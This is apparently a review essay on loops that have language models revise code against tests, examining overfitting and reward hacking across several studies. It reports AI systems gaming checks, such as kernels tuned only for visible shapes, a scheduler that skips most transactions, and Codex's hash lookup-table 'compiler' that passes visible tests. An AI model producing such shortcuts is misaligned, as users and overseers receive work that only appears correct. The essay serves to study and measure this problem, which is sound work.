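None of the kernels in Zhang and colleagues' study came from a refinement loop. GPT-5.5 wrote the ReLU shortcut in a single attempt, without seeing any test results. The two faulty softmax kernels came from ordinary random sampling, and Agarwal and colleagues stress that there was no optimization pressure.

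A loop could still make such kernels much more common in its final output. Agarwal and colleagues verified 22 genuine speedups by GPT-5.6, with a median of 1.235× and a maximum of 3.057×. A loop that keeps the fastest passing kernel would choose the 283× softmax kernel over any of these and base further revisions on it.

If a loop's final program contains a shortcut, the feedback may have led the model to write it, or the model may have written it anyway and the loop selected it. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing how often programs with shortcuts appear in the first drafts and in later revisions, before the loop selects among them.

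## Correctness and speed over successive rounds on short programs

ECCO, the 2024 benchmark by Waghjale and colleagues, allows part of that comparison. Its loops always continue from the newest program and never choose among candidates, so any change in the results comes from what the model wrote after receiving feedback. The models it tested are weak by today's standards, so the differences between kinds of feedback are more informative than the scores.

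### Three kinds of feedback

In the main task, the model receives a correct but slow Python program from a programming contest and tries to make it run faster and use less memory. The test set has 794 such programs for 48 problems, each with about three public tests for the loop and 20 private tests for grading.

The model first rewrites the program without feedback. It then revises its rewrite using its own criticism, the execution results on the public tests (or an error log), or both. When it uses both, it receives the results before generating the criticism.

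The table shows pass@1 on the private tests and the average speedup for four of the six models.

| Model | First rewrite | Self-criticism | Execution results | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.6%, 1.64× | 47.8%, 2.72× | 60.8%, 2.19× | 58.8%, 2.39× |
| CodeLlama-13B | 57.5%, 1.44× | 15.8%, 2.02× | 54.6%, 1.51× | 16.2%, 1.37× |
| StarCoder2-15B | 49.4%, 1.49× | 26.7%, 1.55× | 39.5%, 1.49× | 26.1%, 2.13× |
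| DeepSeekCoder-7B | 29.8%, 2.11× | 13.6%, 2.73× | 27.4%, 2.34× | 19.6%, 3.54× |

Correctness fell for all six models with every kind of feedback. It fell least with execution results, by 2.4 to 13.3 percentage points, compared with 16.2 to 41.7 points with self-criticism.

For most of the models, the largest drop in correctness came with the first rewrite, before any feedback. The original programs were all correct, but GPT-4o's first rewrite broke a third of them and DeepSeekCoder's broke 70%. A model that returned every program unchanged would score 100% on pass@1 with a speedup of 1.0×, so the metric favors models that change little. With two worked examples in the prompt, the instruction-tuned CodeLlama reached a speedup of 1.63× but got only 22.5% of programs right. With the same prompt, the version without instruction tuning got 46.4% right but barely changed their speed (1.02×).

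The average speedups are hard to interpret because Waghjale and colleagues don't specify whether the averages exclude incorrect programs. Their separate count of programs that became faster appears to include incorrect ones. With self-criticism, 16.1% of WizardCoder's programs ran faster than the originals, but only 8.5% were correct, so at least 47% of the faster programs must have been wrong. For every model, feedback from execution results made the most programs faster. Self-criticism gave GPT-4o a higher average speedup than execution results did (2.72× against 2.19×) but made fewer of its programs faster (42.5% against 48.8%).

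In a second task, the model writes a program from the problem description. GPT-4o solved 25 of the 48 problems before refinement. That number stayed at 25 after refinement with execution results, but fell to 18 with self-criticism and 23 with both. With execution results, the share of contest submissions that GPT-4o's programs beat on running time rose from 46.0% to 52.6%. DeepSeekCoder solved 10 problems with execution results, up from 9, but its share fell from 59.0% to 55.1%.

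### How much of the loss is overfitting?

ECCO's private tests give a fair measure of whether programs still work, but Waghjale and colleagues don't report how many of the failing programs had passed the public tests. After refinement with execution results, 39.2% of GPT-4o's programs failed the private tests, so the overfitting rate, meaning the share of programs that passed the public tests but failed the private ones, could be anywhere from 0% to 39.2%. The range for the first rewrites is 0% to 33.4%, so the rate could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

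Much of the loss in correctness probably comes from ordinary bugs introduced during rewriting rather than overfitting to the visible tests. Self-criticism uses no test results, yet it reduced correctness far more than execution results did. The execution report also omits the test inputs and expected outputs, so the model could hardly have tailored its code to them, although an error log might reveal a little.

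The prompts may also have encouraged unnecessary changes. The self-criticism prompt asks why the code is "incorrect or inefficient", even if it is neither. None of the prompts printed for the editing task includes the problem description, so the model has to work out the program's purpose from the code.

Waghjale and colleagues also ran the loops for one to four rounds. Pass@1 kept falling with all three kinds of feedback, though more slowly with execution results. Speed improved over the rounds with self-criticism and with execution results.

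This is weak evidence that more rounds generally do harm. The experiment used only DeepSeekCoder, which had already broken most of the programs in its first rewrite. Its scores also vary between tables, and the paper doesn't explain why. The first rewrite scored 29.8% in the main results but 32.9% in each of three repeat runs. That difference is larger than the 2.4 points the same model lost with execution feedback.

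### Repairs and breakages

A falling pass rate doesn't require the model to get worse at programming or to start exploiting the tests. Suppose that in each round it breaks a share *b* of the correct programs and repairs a share *r* of the wrong ones. If the pass rate is *P* before a round, then afterwards it is

*P*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *P*)*r*.

With constant *b* and *r*, the pass rate rises or falls toward *r*/(*r* + *b*). The following table assumes that the model breaks 10% of correct programs and repairs 5% of wrong ones. In the last two rows, an acceptance rule catches nine out of ten breakages and restores the earlier program, which lowers *b* to 1%.

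| Acceptance rule | Start | After 1 round | After 4 | After 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the revision | 67% | 62% | 51% | 40% | 33% |
| Always keep the revision | 20% | 22% | 26% | 31% | 33% |
| Reject detected breakages | 67% | 68% | 71% | 75% | 83% |
| Reject detected breakages | 20% | 24% | 34% | 49% | 83% |

The same model improves a weak set of programs but damages a strong one. ECCO's loops keep every revision, so even a simple rule for which revisions to accept might have reversed some of their losses.

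The broken programs that the rule misses are overfitted. The assumption that the model repairs 5% of them per round is generous, because the feedback doesn't show that they need repair.

### Repairing programs that already pass

Waghjale and colleagues tested that kind of repair directly. ECCO-FIX contains 157 pairs in which the input program passes all the public tests but fails a few private ones, so every input program is overfitted by the definition used here. The table shows how many programs passed all the tests afterwards. "Plain instruction" means a single rewrite without feedback.

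| Model | Plain instruction | Self-criticism | Execution results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 17.1% | 7.6% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeekCoder | 12.7% | 5.7% | 15.2% |
| CodeGemma | 10.8% | 3.1% | 10.8% |
| WizardCoder | 20.3% | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| StarCoder2 | 12.1% | 9.5% | 8.9% |

Waghjale and colleagues conclude that execution feedback can help models write correct programs. CodeLlama's results fit that conclusion, since it went from about 27 repaired programs to 58, but DeepSeekCoder gained only about four. WizardCoder repaired about nine fewer programs than with plain instruction, and StarCoder2 about five fewer. Excluding CodeLlama, the average is 12.4% with execution results and 14.0% without feedback.

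The input program passes every public test, so running those tests can't expose its error. If the model's rewrite also passes, the feedback marks it as correct. Execution feedback can still help when the rewrite introduces a new error that the public tests catch. A second revision also gives the model another chance to replace the faulty code, whatever the feedback contains. The paper doesn't explain why CodeLlama benefited so much more than the other models.

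Even for CodeLlama, 63% of the programs were still wrong, and we don't know how many of those passed the public tests. The experiment also left out GPT-4o, the strongest model in the main study.

### Afterburner: a loop with a rising pass rate

*Afterburner* reports the opposite trend from ECCO, with more programs passing after more rounds. Its prompt includes the problem description, the current program and a short performance report with the program's pass or fail result, running time, peak memory use and an "integral" score that adds up its memory use over time. The model writes a new version, and the loop keeps whichever of the two does better on the chosen measure. The paper doesn't specify how a failing program ranks against a passing one, but presumably the passing one ranks higher.

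The experiments use Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model, trained in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate faster solutions. Direct preference optimization teaches it to prefer the better of two solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own programs, and its reward depends on the results of running them. The largest correctness reward is for repairing a failing program, and the largest penalty is for breaking a working one.

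The benchmark, Venus, has 300 Python test problems from LeetCode, with an average of about 107 human solutions each. The time and memory scores below are the average percentage of human solutions that the program matches or beats.

| Training method | Round | Pass rate | Time score | Memory score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4 | 48.33% | 26.61 | 24.39 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10 | 48.67% | 26.78 | 25.30 |
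| Preference optimization | 4 | 51.67% | 28.45 | 28.03 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 57.00% | 40.81 | 40.68 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 | 61.67% | 45.17 | 48.05 |

The model trained by imitation hardly changed after the fourth round, and *Afterburner* reports that preference optimization also leveled off. The model trained by reinforcement learning kept improving for longer, but it had already reached a pass rate of 61.67% by round eight. The abstract gives that model's overall gains as 47% to 62% in pass rate and 31% to 45% in efficiency. Elsewhere, the paper describes the 45% as the integral score, but its table gives 38.95 for that score and 45.17 for time.

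Much of the later gain in efficiency came from solving more problems. If failed programs score zero, as seems likely, the passing programs ran at least as fast as about 72% of human solutions in round four and 73% in round ten. On that assumption, the higher pass rate alone accounts for about three quarters of the increase in the time score.

Feedback helped the model trained by reinforcement learning most. Removing it lowered that model's pass rate in round four from 57.00% to 52.51% and its time score from 40.81 to 34.15. The model trained by imitation lost 2.0 points on pass rate and 1.2 on time. Reinforcement learning may not explain all of this difference, because the model trained with it had first trained on 2,071 responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, and it writes out its reasoning before the code. A better starting model helps more than extra rounds do. OpenAI's o4-mini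 passed 89.11% of the problems and scored 56.85 on time without the loop.

### What Afterburner's pass rate measures

For each Venus problem, GPT-4o wrote a program to generate test inputs. The researchers kept a test only if all the collected human solutions gave the same output on it. This is a sensible way to avoid faulty tests, and it can produce far more tests than a contest page provides.

The printed procedure, however, has a single set of tests, which the loop uses in every round, and the paper describes no second set for grading. It calls the 300 problems "held-out" because the model didn't train on them. That guards against memorized solutions but doesn't show which tests graded the final programs. The 61.67% is probably a pass rate on visible tests.

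If so, the loop's acceptance rule would prevent the pass rate from falling. Only another passing program can replace a passing one, so repairs accumulate and the loop discards the breakages that the tests detect. The pass rate would rise in the same way even if some repairs worked only on the tested inputs.

This loop may overfit less than one with detailed feedback, because the model receives only a single pass or fail result and a few totals, but the paper doesn't measure overfitting. The EvalPerf results of Hajizadeh and Jana, whose loop also keeps earlier programs, are better evidence because the grading used many more inputs than the loop did.

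After eight rounds, the version of Afterburner trained by reinforcement learning wrote programs that ran faster than every human solution on 8.0% of the problems (24 out of 300), compared with 7.0% for o4-mini. The paper attributes this result to unusual and highly optimized code. Some of these programs may be real discoveries, but others could be fast because they skip work that the tests don't require, so they would be especially worth checking on new inputs. On another 7.3% of the problems, the same model's programs were correct but slower than every human solution.

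### Asking for improvements without running tests

Programs can also get worse over many rounds when there are no visible tests to overfit. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, gave four models 50 exercises from DS-1000, a collection of data-science tasks in Python. Each model answered each exercise once, then revised its answer 11 times. Some revision requests were vague, such as "improve it" or "refine it", and others asked for maximum speed or readability. Javaji and colleagues ran unit tests on every version but never showed the models the results.

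The two strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-20B, did best on their first answers. When asked for speed, Claude passed 90% of the exercises at first. Pass rates then dropped quickly, often to almost zero by the fourth version. The weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, also declined and didn't recover. When the requests were vague, Claude's code grew to more than 40 times its original number of lines. Javaji and colleagues don't report running times, so we can't tell whether the requests for speed made the code faster.

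This collapse is worse than it would be in a normal loop because, after the first answer, the prompt contained only the previous version and the request to improve it. Without the exercise in the prompt, the model could change a function name or output format that the tests required. ECCO's editing prompts also omit the problem description, but they include an instruction to preserve what the program does. Afterburner repeats the full description in every round.

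The failures can be accidental. In one plotting exercise, Llama 3.1 8B received the request "make it better" each time, and 10 of its 12 versions passed. The fifth failed because of an undefined name, and the sixth because a string had no closing quotation marks. A loop that ran even one visible test could have rejected both and gone back to the fourth version.

By contrast, the same procedure raised Llama's accuracy on 50 difficult mathematics problems from 6.9% to 40.5% over the 12 versions. Requests to explain each step in more detail worked best. Forgetting the original question may harm a model less in mathematics because a written solution often restates the problem, whereas code rarely records everything its users expect.

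## What happens over 100 optimization steps

Afterburner ran for ten rounds and Javaji and colleagues stopped at twelve versions, but many optimizers run for a hundred steps or more. Zhao and colleagues studied runs of that length in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier paper that they include as an appendix to SpecBench. They work at Weco AI, which builds such optimizers, and three of the four helped write AIDE, a well-known one. Weco therefore has a commercial interest in the subject, but the results do little to make its products look good.

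### Visible gains without private gains

The study used 43 GPU-kernel tasks from KernelBench and ten problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of past programming contests. Nobody knows the best possible answer to the contest problems, which include scheduling and packing, so a program earns a score on each test instance instead of passing or failing. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted every task three times, with 100 steps per attempt. At each step the model edited a program and the loop measured its visible score. A tree search then chose which version to develop next, which could be an earlier one.

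Each task also had a private score that the loop never used. For the contest problems, this was the score on the full hidden set of instances. For the kernels, Zhao and colleagues used the finished kernel in training a complete AI model and measured throughput, the amount of data processed per second.

A run counts as reward hacking if the visible score improves and the private score doesn't. For a kernel, this means the visible speedup is above 1.0× and the private run either fails or shows a speedup of 1.0× or less. The hacking rate is the share of runs that count as reward hacking. The hacking gap is the visible improvement minus the private improvement, each relative to the starting score. A kernel that is 1.8× as fast on its own but leaves training speed unchanged has a gap of 0.8.

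| Model | Kernels, rate | Kernels, gap | ALE-Bench, rate | ALE-Bench, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% ± 0.8 | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 43.3% ± 19.3 | 2.24 ± 2.10 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% ± 4.1 | 0.96 ± 0.24 | 55.7% ± 5.8 | 1.84 ± 1.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% ± 3.1 | 0.70 ± 0.07 | 33.3% ± 13.1 | 0.83 ± 0.08 |

The paper doesn't define the ± figures, which probably describe the spread over the three trials. On ALE-Bench, one problem changes a trial's rate by ten percentage points, so the differences between models there mean little.

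The average rates in this table are 78.5% for kernels and 44.1% for ALE-Bench. The paper's headline figures differ (73.8% and 46.8%), apparently because they also include runs in which the model reviewed its own work.

### A faster kernel in the same training run

The kernel rate is hard to interpret, because a correct and faster kernel may do almost nothing for the training run around it. Amdahl's law describes the effect. If a kernel takes up a share *f* of the running time and becomes *s* times as fast, the speedup of the whole program is

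1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Suppose one training step takes 100 milliseconds, including 2 milliseconds in the kernel, and the model doubles the kernel's speed without changing its output. The step now takes 99 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.01×. If the new kernel needs its data in a different layout and the conversion takes 1 millisecond, the step takes 100 milliseconds again and the run counts as reward hacking.

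Measurement noise can have the same effect. If the measured speedup has a standard deviation of 2%, a true speedup of 1.01× will be measured as 1.0× or less about 31% of the time. But in a model where the same kernel takes 40 of the 100 milliseconds, doubling its speed gives a 1.25× speedup, which nobody would call a hack.

In the first case the hacking gap is about 1.0, because the kernel became 100% faster while training barely sped up. The three models' average gaps on kernels range from 0.70 to 0.96. Legitimate kernels with speedups of 1.7× to 2× would therefore produce gaps of about the same size in workloads that they barely speed up.

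Some of the runs probably involved real faults. Zhao and colleagues mention kernels that disable gradients (the information a model needs in order to learn), work only for certain shapes, or change the precision of the whole program. A kernel without gradients could pass a check of its output and then fail in training. The paper doesn't report how many runs had such faults and how many had a sound kernel that was too small a part of the workload. Training throughput is a sensible measure for users, but it can't show how often the kernels had overfitted.

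### Testing the kernel by itself

*Gaming Without an Attacker* avoids this difficulty by timing the kernel alone on a configuration the loop never ran, such as a new size. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 worked on 22 scientific and cryptographic kernels for Apple's graphics processors. The loop was a strict chain that kept a new kernel only if it beat the previous best.

In 53 runs, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the original on the visible configurations. Sixteen of these kernels (30%) either gave wrong answers on the held-out configuration or gained no more than 2% there. Two of these 16 cases were harmless because the original kernel already ran close to the hardware's limit at the held-out size. Another 12 kernels gave correct answers but lost most or all of their speedup, in most cases because the model tuned a branch for the visible settings and neglected the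 rest. The remaining two gave wrong answers, an overfitting rate for correctness of about 4% across the 53 runs.

The 30% figure may be too low. Three task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and four of the winning kernels count as successes even though they contain code written specifically for it.

These runs lasted only 10 to 15 steps and used newer models, so the difference between 30% and 78.5% doesn't isolate the effect of the private score. It does suggest that much of the higher figure comes from measuring a whole training run.

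### From step 10 to step 100

Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between visible and private success on kernels grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. They suggest that most of the legitimate gains come in the early steps and that later steps increasingly exploit the visible score.

The same growth could occur even if the faster kernels were no more likely to be hacks at the end than at the beginning. Suppose 40% of tasks have a visible speedup by step 10 and 80% by step 100, and that 70% of the faster kernels fail to speed up training at both steps. The share of tasks counted as reward hacking then doubles from 28% to 56%, only because more tasks have a visible speedup. The study doesn't report the failure rate among kernels with a visible speedup at each step, which it would need to show that longer searches produce worse kernels.

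It is also unclear what the two percentages measure. The abstract describes them as the share of reward hacking, while the results section describes them as the share of tasks with visible success minus the share with private success. Neither definition is easy to reconcile with the final hacking rate of 78.5%. Under the second, about a fifth of the tasks would have to show faster training without a visible speedup, unless the two figures cover different runs.

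*Gaming Without an Attacker* provides some more direct evidence by tracing the scores of three runs step by step. In each run, the visible and held-out scores moved together until the model introduced code specialized for the visible configurations. After that, the visible score kept rising while the kernel became slower than the original on the held-out configuration, or gave wrong answers there. The runs were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how common this is.

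### Overfitting on contest problems

ALE-Bench is the better test of overfitting because its visible and private instances belong to the same problem. If a scheduling program has really improved, it should usually do better on both. The 44.1% rate that Zhao and colleagues report there is therefore more worrying than the higher rate for kernels, though it comes from only ten problems and they don't report how it changed over the 100 steps.

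Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, ran a similar check with four other search systems. They also used ten ALE-Bench problems and 100 steps, then re-scored the visible winners on the private instances. Of the 30 results they counted, nine improved on the private instances, nine got worse and 12 didn't change. (Their problem-by-problem table lists 35 results, but the same number of losses.)

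The overfitting rate depends heavily on the definition. It is 30% if only a drop in the private score counts as overfitting. Zhao and colleagues also count an unchanged private score, which would raise the rate to 70% if the visible score had improved in all 30 cases.

Six of the nine losses were small, at under 70 points on the contest site's rating scale, and the other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. Systems also got very different results on the same problem. On one, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 private points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the problem predicts overfitting better than the system does, but this conclusion rests mainly on one problem, where three of the four systems lost points. No other problem had more than one loss.

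Much of a long search also contributes nothing to the final program. On ALE-Bench, the winning program typically appeared about halfway through the run and was only four edits away from the starting program. Across all 121 runs in the study, including some on mathematical problems, about 30% of the lines that models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. This share rose during nearly every run.

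The most common type of edit was changing a number, such as how fast a search narrows. On the mathematical problems, an ordinary tuning program often did this just as well. With 24 trials, it matched or beat the full run's final score for 13 of the 15 unfinished programs in the comparison. Tuning numbers can improve a heuristic, but with few visible instances it can also easily overfit to them.

The worst-case guarantee for pass-or-fail tests has a counterpart for scores like these, which *Gaming Without an Attacker* proves for *N* randomly drawn instances and feedback that amounts to *k* yes-or-no answers. With confidence 1 − *d*, the true average score is at most

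*r* = *B* √(((*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/*d*)) / (2*N*))

below the visible average, where *B* is the range of possible scores. If the loop reports only whether each of 100 candidates beat the current best, then at 95% confidence and with 50 instances, *r* is 85% of the whole range. Getting it down to 10% would take about 3,650 instances.

### Asking the model to review its own search

Zhao and colleagues also tested a remedy they call retrospection. From time to time, the loop shows the model the history of its search, including the versions it tried, the changes between them and their scores. The model then judges whether the search is exploiting quirks of the benchmark. If it answers yes, the loop adds a warning to later prompts. The tests and the rule for choosing programs stay the same.

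The experiments tested reviews at random, with a 10%, 15% or 20% chance after each step, and reviews whenever the visible score reached a new high. The table shows the average hacking rate for the three models.

| When the model reviewed its search | Kernels | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| 10% chance after each step | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| 15% chance after each step | 61.5% | 42.7% |
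| 20% chance after each step | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new visible best | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing each new best gave the lowest rate on kernels and the highest on ALE-Bench, possibly because a kernel written for one shape often contains a condition that a reviewer can recognize, while a number tuned to a few contest instances is hard to spot. That could explain why reviews didn't help on ALE-Bench, but not why the rate rose by 20.7 points. With only ten problems, the rise may be largely due to chance.

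The random reviews on kernels are just as puzzling. The three settings give an average of 10, 15 or 20 reviews per 100-step run, and only the middle one helped. The 17-point drop is much larger than the spread between trials without reviews, but it is hard to see why 15 reviews should work when 10 and 20 don't. I would want to see the result repeated before relying on it.

A lower hacking rate doesn't necessarily mean better programs. A run counts as reward hacking only if the visible score improves, so a model that left every program unchanged would have a rate of 0%. Zhao and colleagues don't report whether retrospection raised the private scores.

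### A search through 2,500 designs

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, ran a much longer search with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's population-based optimizer, to improve accuracy rather than speed. The programs were probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve started from a standard design and tried about 2,500 others, which it ranked by their error on validation data.

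The test error below is a weighted average over several kinds of requests. The last column shows how often the probe missed jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The search's score didn't include jailbreaks.

| Probe | Test error | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting design | 3.53% | 2.40% |
| From early in the search | 2.87% | 42.28% |
| From the end of the search | 2.53% | 11.28% |

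The long search produced a better probe overall, and the later design did better on the test data than the earlier one. But both were worse than the starting design at detecting jailbreaks.

The improvement on the test data was also smaller than Kramár and colleagues expected from the validation results. They attribute this to noise in the evaluation. A probe's accuracy depends partly on the random numbers its training starts from, so the search was partly selecting lucky starts, much as a loop that times each program once selects lucky timings. They reduced the problem by training each design from several random starts. Deliberate differences between the validation and test data may also have contributed. For example, the ordinary requests unrelated to cybersecurity included no coding questions in the validation set and only coding questions in the test set.

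### Longer runs or more runs

A fixed budget allows one long search or several shorter ones. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared three evolutionary search methods on five tasks, running each method 40 times for 200 steps. From these runs, they calculated the expected best score for any smaller number of runs and steps. Each run keeps its best program and the study has no held-out tests, so extra steps may fail to raise the score but can't lower it.

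The best way to divide the candidates among runs varied widely. With about 800 candidates on PRISM, a task about assigning work to AI servers, the method EvoX did best with four runs of 196 steps, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 steps. The ranking of the methods also changed with the number of runs. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud servers, EvoX came last with one run and first with 40. A comparison based on a single long run can therefore pick the wrong method. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that independent attempts can often match evolutionary search while generating a fraction of the text.

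More runs also brought more chances to find a flaw in the scoring. In one task, the program has to schedule three sets of 100 database transactions so that they finish as early as possible. The validity check rejects schedules that repeat a transaction, but not schedules that leave some out. The best program from a third method, AdaEvolve, scheduled one transaction from each set and skipped the other 297. It scored 21,277, compared with 4,386 for the best program from EvoX, which scheduled all 300.

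Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this trick. The chance of it appearing would have been 5% in a study with one run and about 15% in a study with three. The trick still distorts the single-run comparison, in which AdaEvolve has the highest average score, 4,766. If both runs scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged roughly 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last.

It also changes how to interpret one of Oved and colleagues' examples of wasted steps, in which AdaEvolve peaked on this task after 40 steps and gained nothing from the remaining 160. The peak score came from the program that skips 297 transactions, so a schedule that included every transaction was unlikely to beat it.

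Testing on new transactions wouldn't have exposed this program, because it can skip almost all the transactions in any input and still pass the same check. The evaluator needs to count the transactions in the schedule.

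## Evidence from loops that build or repair software

When a loop rewards speed, a program can score higher by skipping work. This makes it hard to tell in optimization studies whether a wrong program came from the reward for speed or from repeated revision against the same tests. Loops that repair or build software help to separate the two causes, because their only goal is code that passes the visible tests. But they start from a broken program or from nothing, so a program that fails the held-out tests may just be unfinished.

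### Repairing reported bugs

Ahmed and colleagues studied 449 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real Python projects. For each issue, one existing tool wrote a patch and another wrote a test from the issue description. The test was supposed to fail on the old code and pass on the patched code. If it did, the loop stopped. Otherwise, the model read the logs, decided whether the patch or the test was at fault, and rewrote the faulty one, for up to 15 rounds. The held-out tests were mainly those the projects' developers had written for the real fix.

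| Model | Stage | Passed the generated test | Resolved the issue | Failed held-out tests | Overfitting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before the loop | 229 | 179 | 50 | 21.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After the loop | 251 | 187 | 64 | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o | Before the loop | 176 | 118 | 58 | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o | After the loop | 198 | 127 | 71 | 35.9% |

The number of resolved issues and the overfitting rate both rose because the loop added patches to the passing group without changing the ones already there. With Claude, it added 22 patches, of which eight were correct and 14 were wrong. The eight correct patches raised the number of resolved issues. The overfitting rate rose because 63.6% of the new patches were wrong, compared with 21.8% of those already in the group. With GPT-4o, the loop also added 22 patches, of which nine were correct and 13 were wrong.

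Someone who merges every patch that passes its generated test would therefore get eight more correct fixes from Claude's loop and 14 more faulty ones. Merging every patch, whether or not it passes, would gain only five correct fixes, because one of the eight was already correct before the loop started and the loop broke two other correct patches. The loop worked only on patches that failed their generated tests, so at least three correct patches had failed, and changing them to pass could only make them worse.

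Ahmed and colleagues didn't compare the 22 patches with fresh attempts at the same issues, so these results don't show that revision made the model more likely to overfit. In three of the 22 cases, the loop rewrote only the test and left the patch unchanged.

They found that low test coverage of the changed lines may signal overfitting, and measuring it needs no held-out tests. For patches that resolved the issue, the generated test typically ran every changed line. For overfitted patches, the median was below 80%. The averages were closer, at 95% and 90%, so this measure would miss many bad patches.

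### When the loop has better tests

Ahmed and colleagues also gave the loop the developers' tests, which it would not normally have. Among the patches that then passed those tests, 13 of Claude's 223 (5.8%) and 22 of GPT-4o's 194 (11.3%) broke existing features.

Even when the models could see the right tests, the loop produced only 25 newly passing patches with Claude and 28 with GPT-4o. Ahmed and colleagues write that the number of issues Claude resolved rose from 229 to 243, but their table lists only 210 resolved afterwards, and they don't explain the difference. On either count, most of the unresolved issues stayed unresolved, so these two models often couldn't write the fix even with a good test.

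With a stronger model, feedback helped only when the tests were good. *ExecCritic* (2026) kept the repairing model the same and changed only who wrote the tests. The model resolved 61.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, without tests, 57.3% with tests from a Qwen model, and 65.3% with tests from GPT-5.6 Sol. The loop couldn't alter the tests in either case, so the poor tests themselves lowered the result.

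In *TDD-Agent* (2026), the model also writes its own tests. The paper reports that pass rates rose over successive rounds for all three models it tried, mostly in the early and middle rounds. DeepSeek gained the most, which the paper attributes to that model's tendency to keep revising after its code first passed its own test. The loop of Ahmed and colleagues stops at that point.

### Building whole programs

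SpecBench, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, requires complete programs instead of patches. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, with about 1,500 lines in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. A task has on average 59 visible tests, each covering one feature, and 93 held-out tests that combine features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately whether it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test might require all three in one query.

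Zhao and colleagues tested Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, three coding agents (models that can edit files and run commands). They paired each agent with three search methods: always continuing from the newest version, keeping the best version so far, and AIDE's tree search.

Nearly every combination passed almost all the visible tests, but the held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's gap between visible and held-out scores was 43 to 48 points with all three search methods. Codex's gap was largest when the search kept the best version so far, while OpenCode's was largest with tree search, so no method was consistently safer. Weaker models reached about the same visible scores as stronger ones but did much worse on the held-out tests.

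### The lookup-table compiler

One task was to write a C compiler. In one run, Codex compiled the visible test programs with GCC, which was already installed on the machine, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" converted the input program into a short code called a hash, looked up the stored output for that hash, and produced a program that printed it. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

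Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. Because AIDE ranked candidates by their scores on the visible tests, it chose the lookup table over this better program. The fault therefore lay in the selection as well as in what the model wrote.

A lookup table like this is easy to detect, because it fails on almost any program that isn't in the table. The real compiler would be harder to judge from a few new tests, since it works on some programs and not others.

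### More steps and larger programs

Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap at every step of the search. The typical gap never disappeared for any agent, and for Codex and Claude Code it started small and grew in the later steps. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap stayed large throughout and often grew. The typical gap changed less when the search kept the best version so far.

The gap between visible and held-out scores can grow even while the programs improve. Suppose a half-built database passes 40% of the visible tests and 20% of the held-out tests, and the finished version passes 100% and 60%. The gap has grown from 20 to 40 points, but the database now passes three times as many held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues' curves show only the gap. They are good evidence that further search didn't close it, but they can't show whether the extra steps ever lowered the held-out score.

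Gaps were also larger on larger tasks. For every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points (the abstract gives 28). Program length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

The number of tests may explain part of it. The larger programs had about as many visible tests as the smaller ones, so each test had far more code to cover:

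| Reference program | Average length | Average visible tests | Lines per visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 lines | 53 | 96 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 lines | 66 | 209 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 lines | 54 | 844 |

The programming language differed too. Seven of the nine shortest tasks use Python, while all the tasks of more than 25,000 lines use C or Go. The study therefore can't show how much the gap would grow with program size if the language and the density of tests stayed the same.

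### Adding visible tests

If the visible tests cover too little, an obvious remedy is to add more. Zhao and colleagues first added visible tests that combined features, then added visible tests about as hard as the held-out ones. They did not change the held-out tests.

With the combined tests, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that extra tests help when the model has missed a requirement but can write the code to meet it. When the combinations are difficult, the tests may instead lead to conflicting changes in the code.

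The evidence for both large changes is fairly weak. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, so each counts for about nine points, and a change of 26 points amounts to about three tests. Some of the improvement could also come from the added tests lowering the visible score, rather than from better code. For example, a database that passes all 15 of its visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 40 points. If it then passes nine of 15 added combined tests, its visible score drops to 80% and the gap to 20 points, although the code hasn't changed. The held-out scores would show whether the code improved, but Zhao and colleagues report only the gap.

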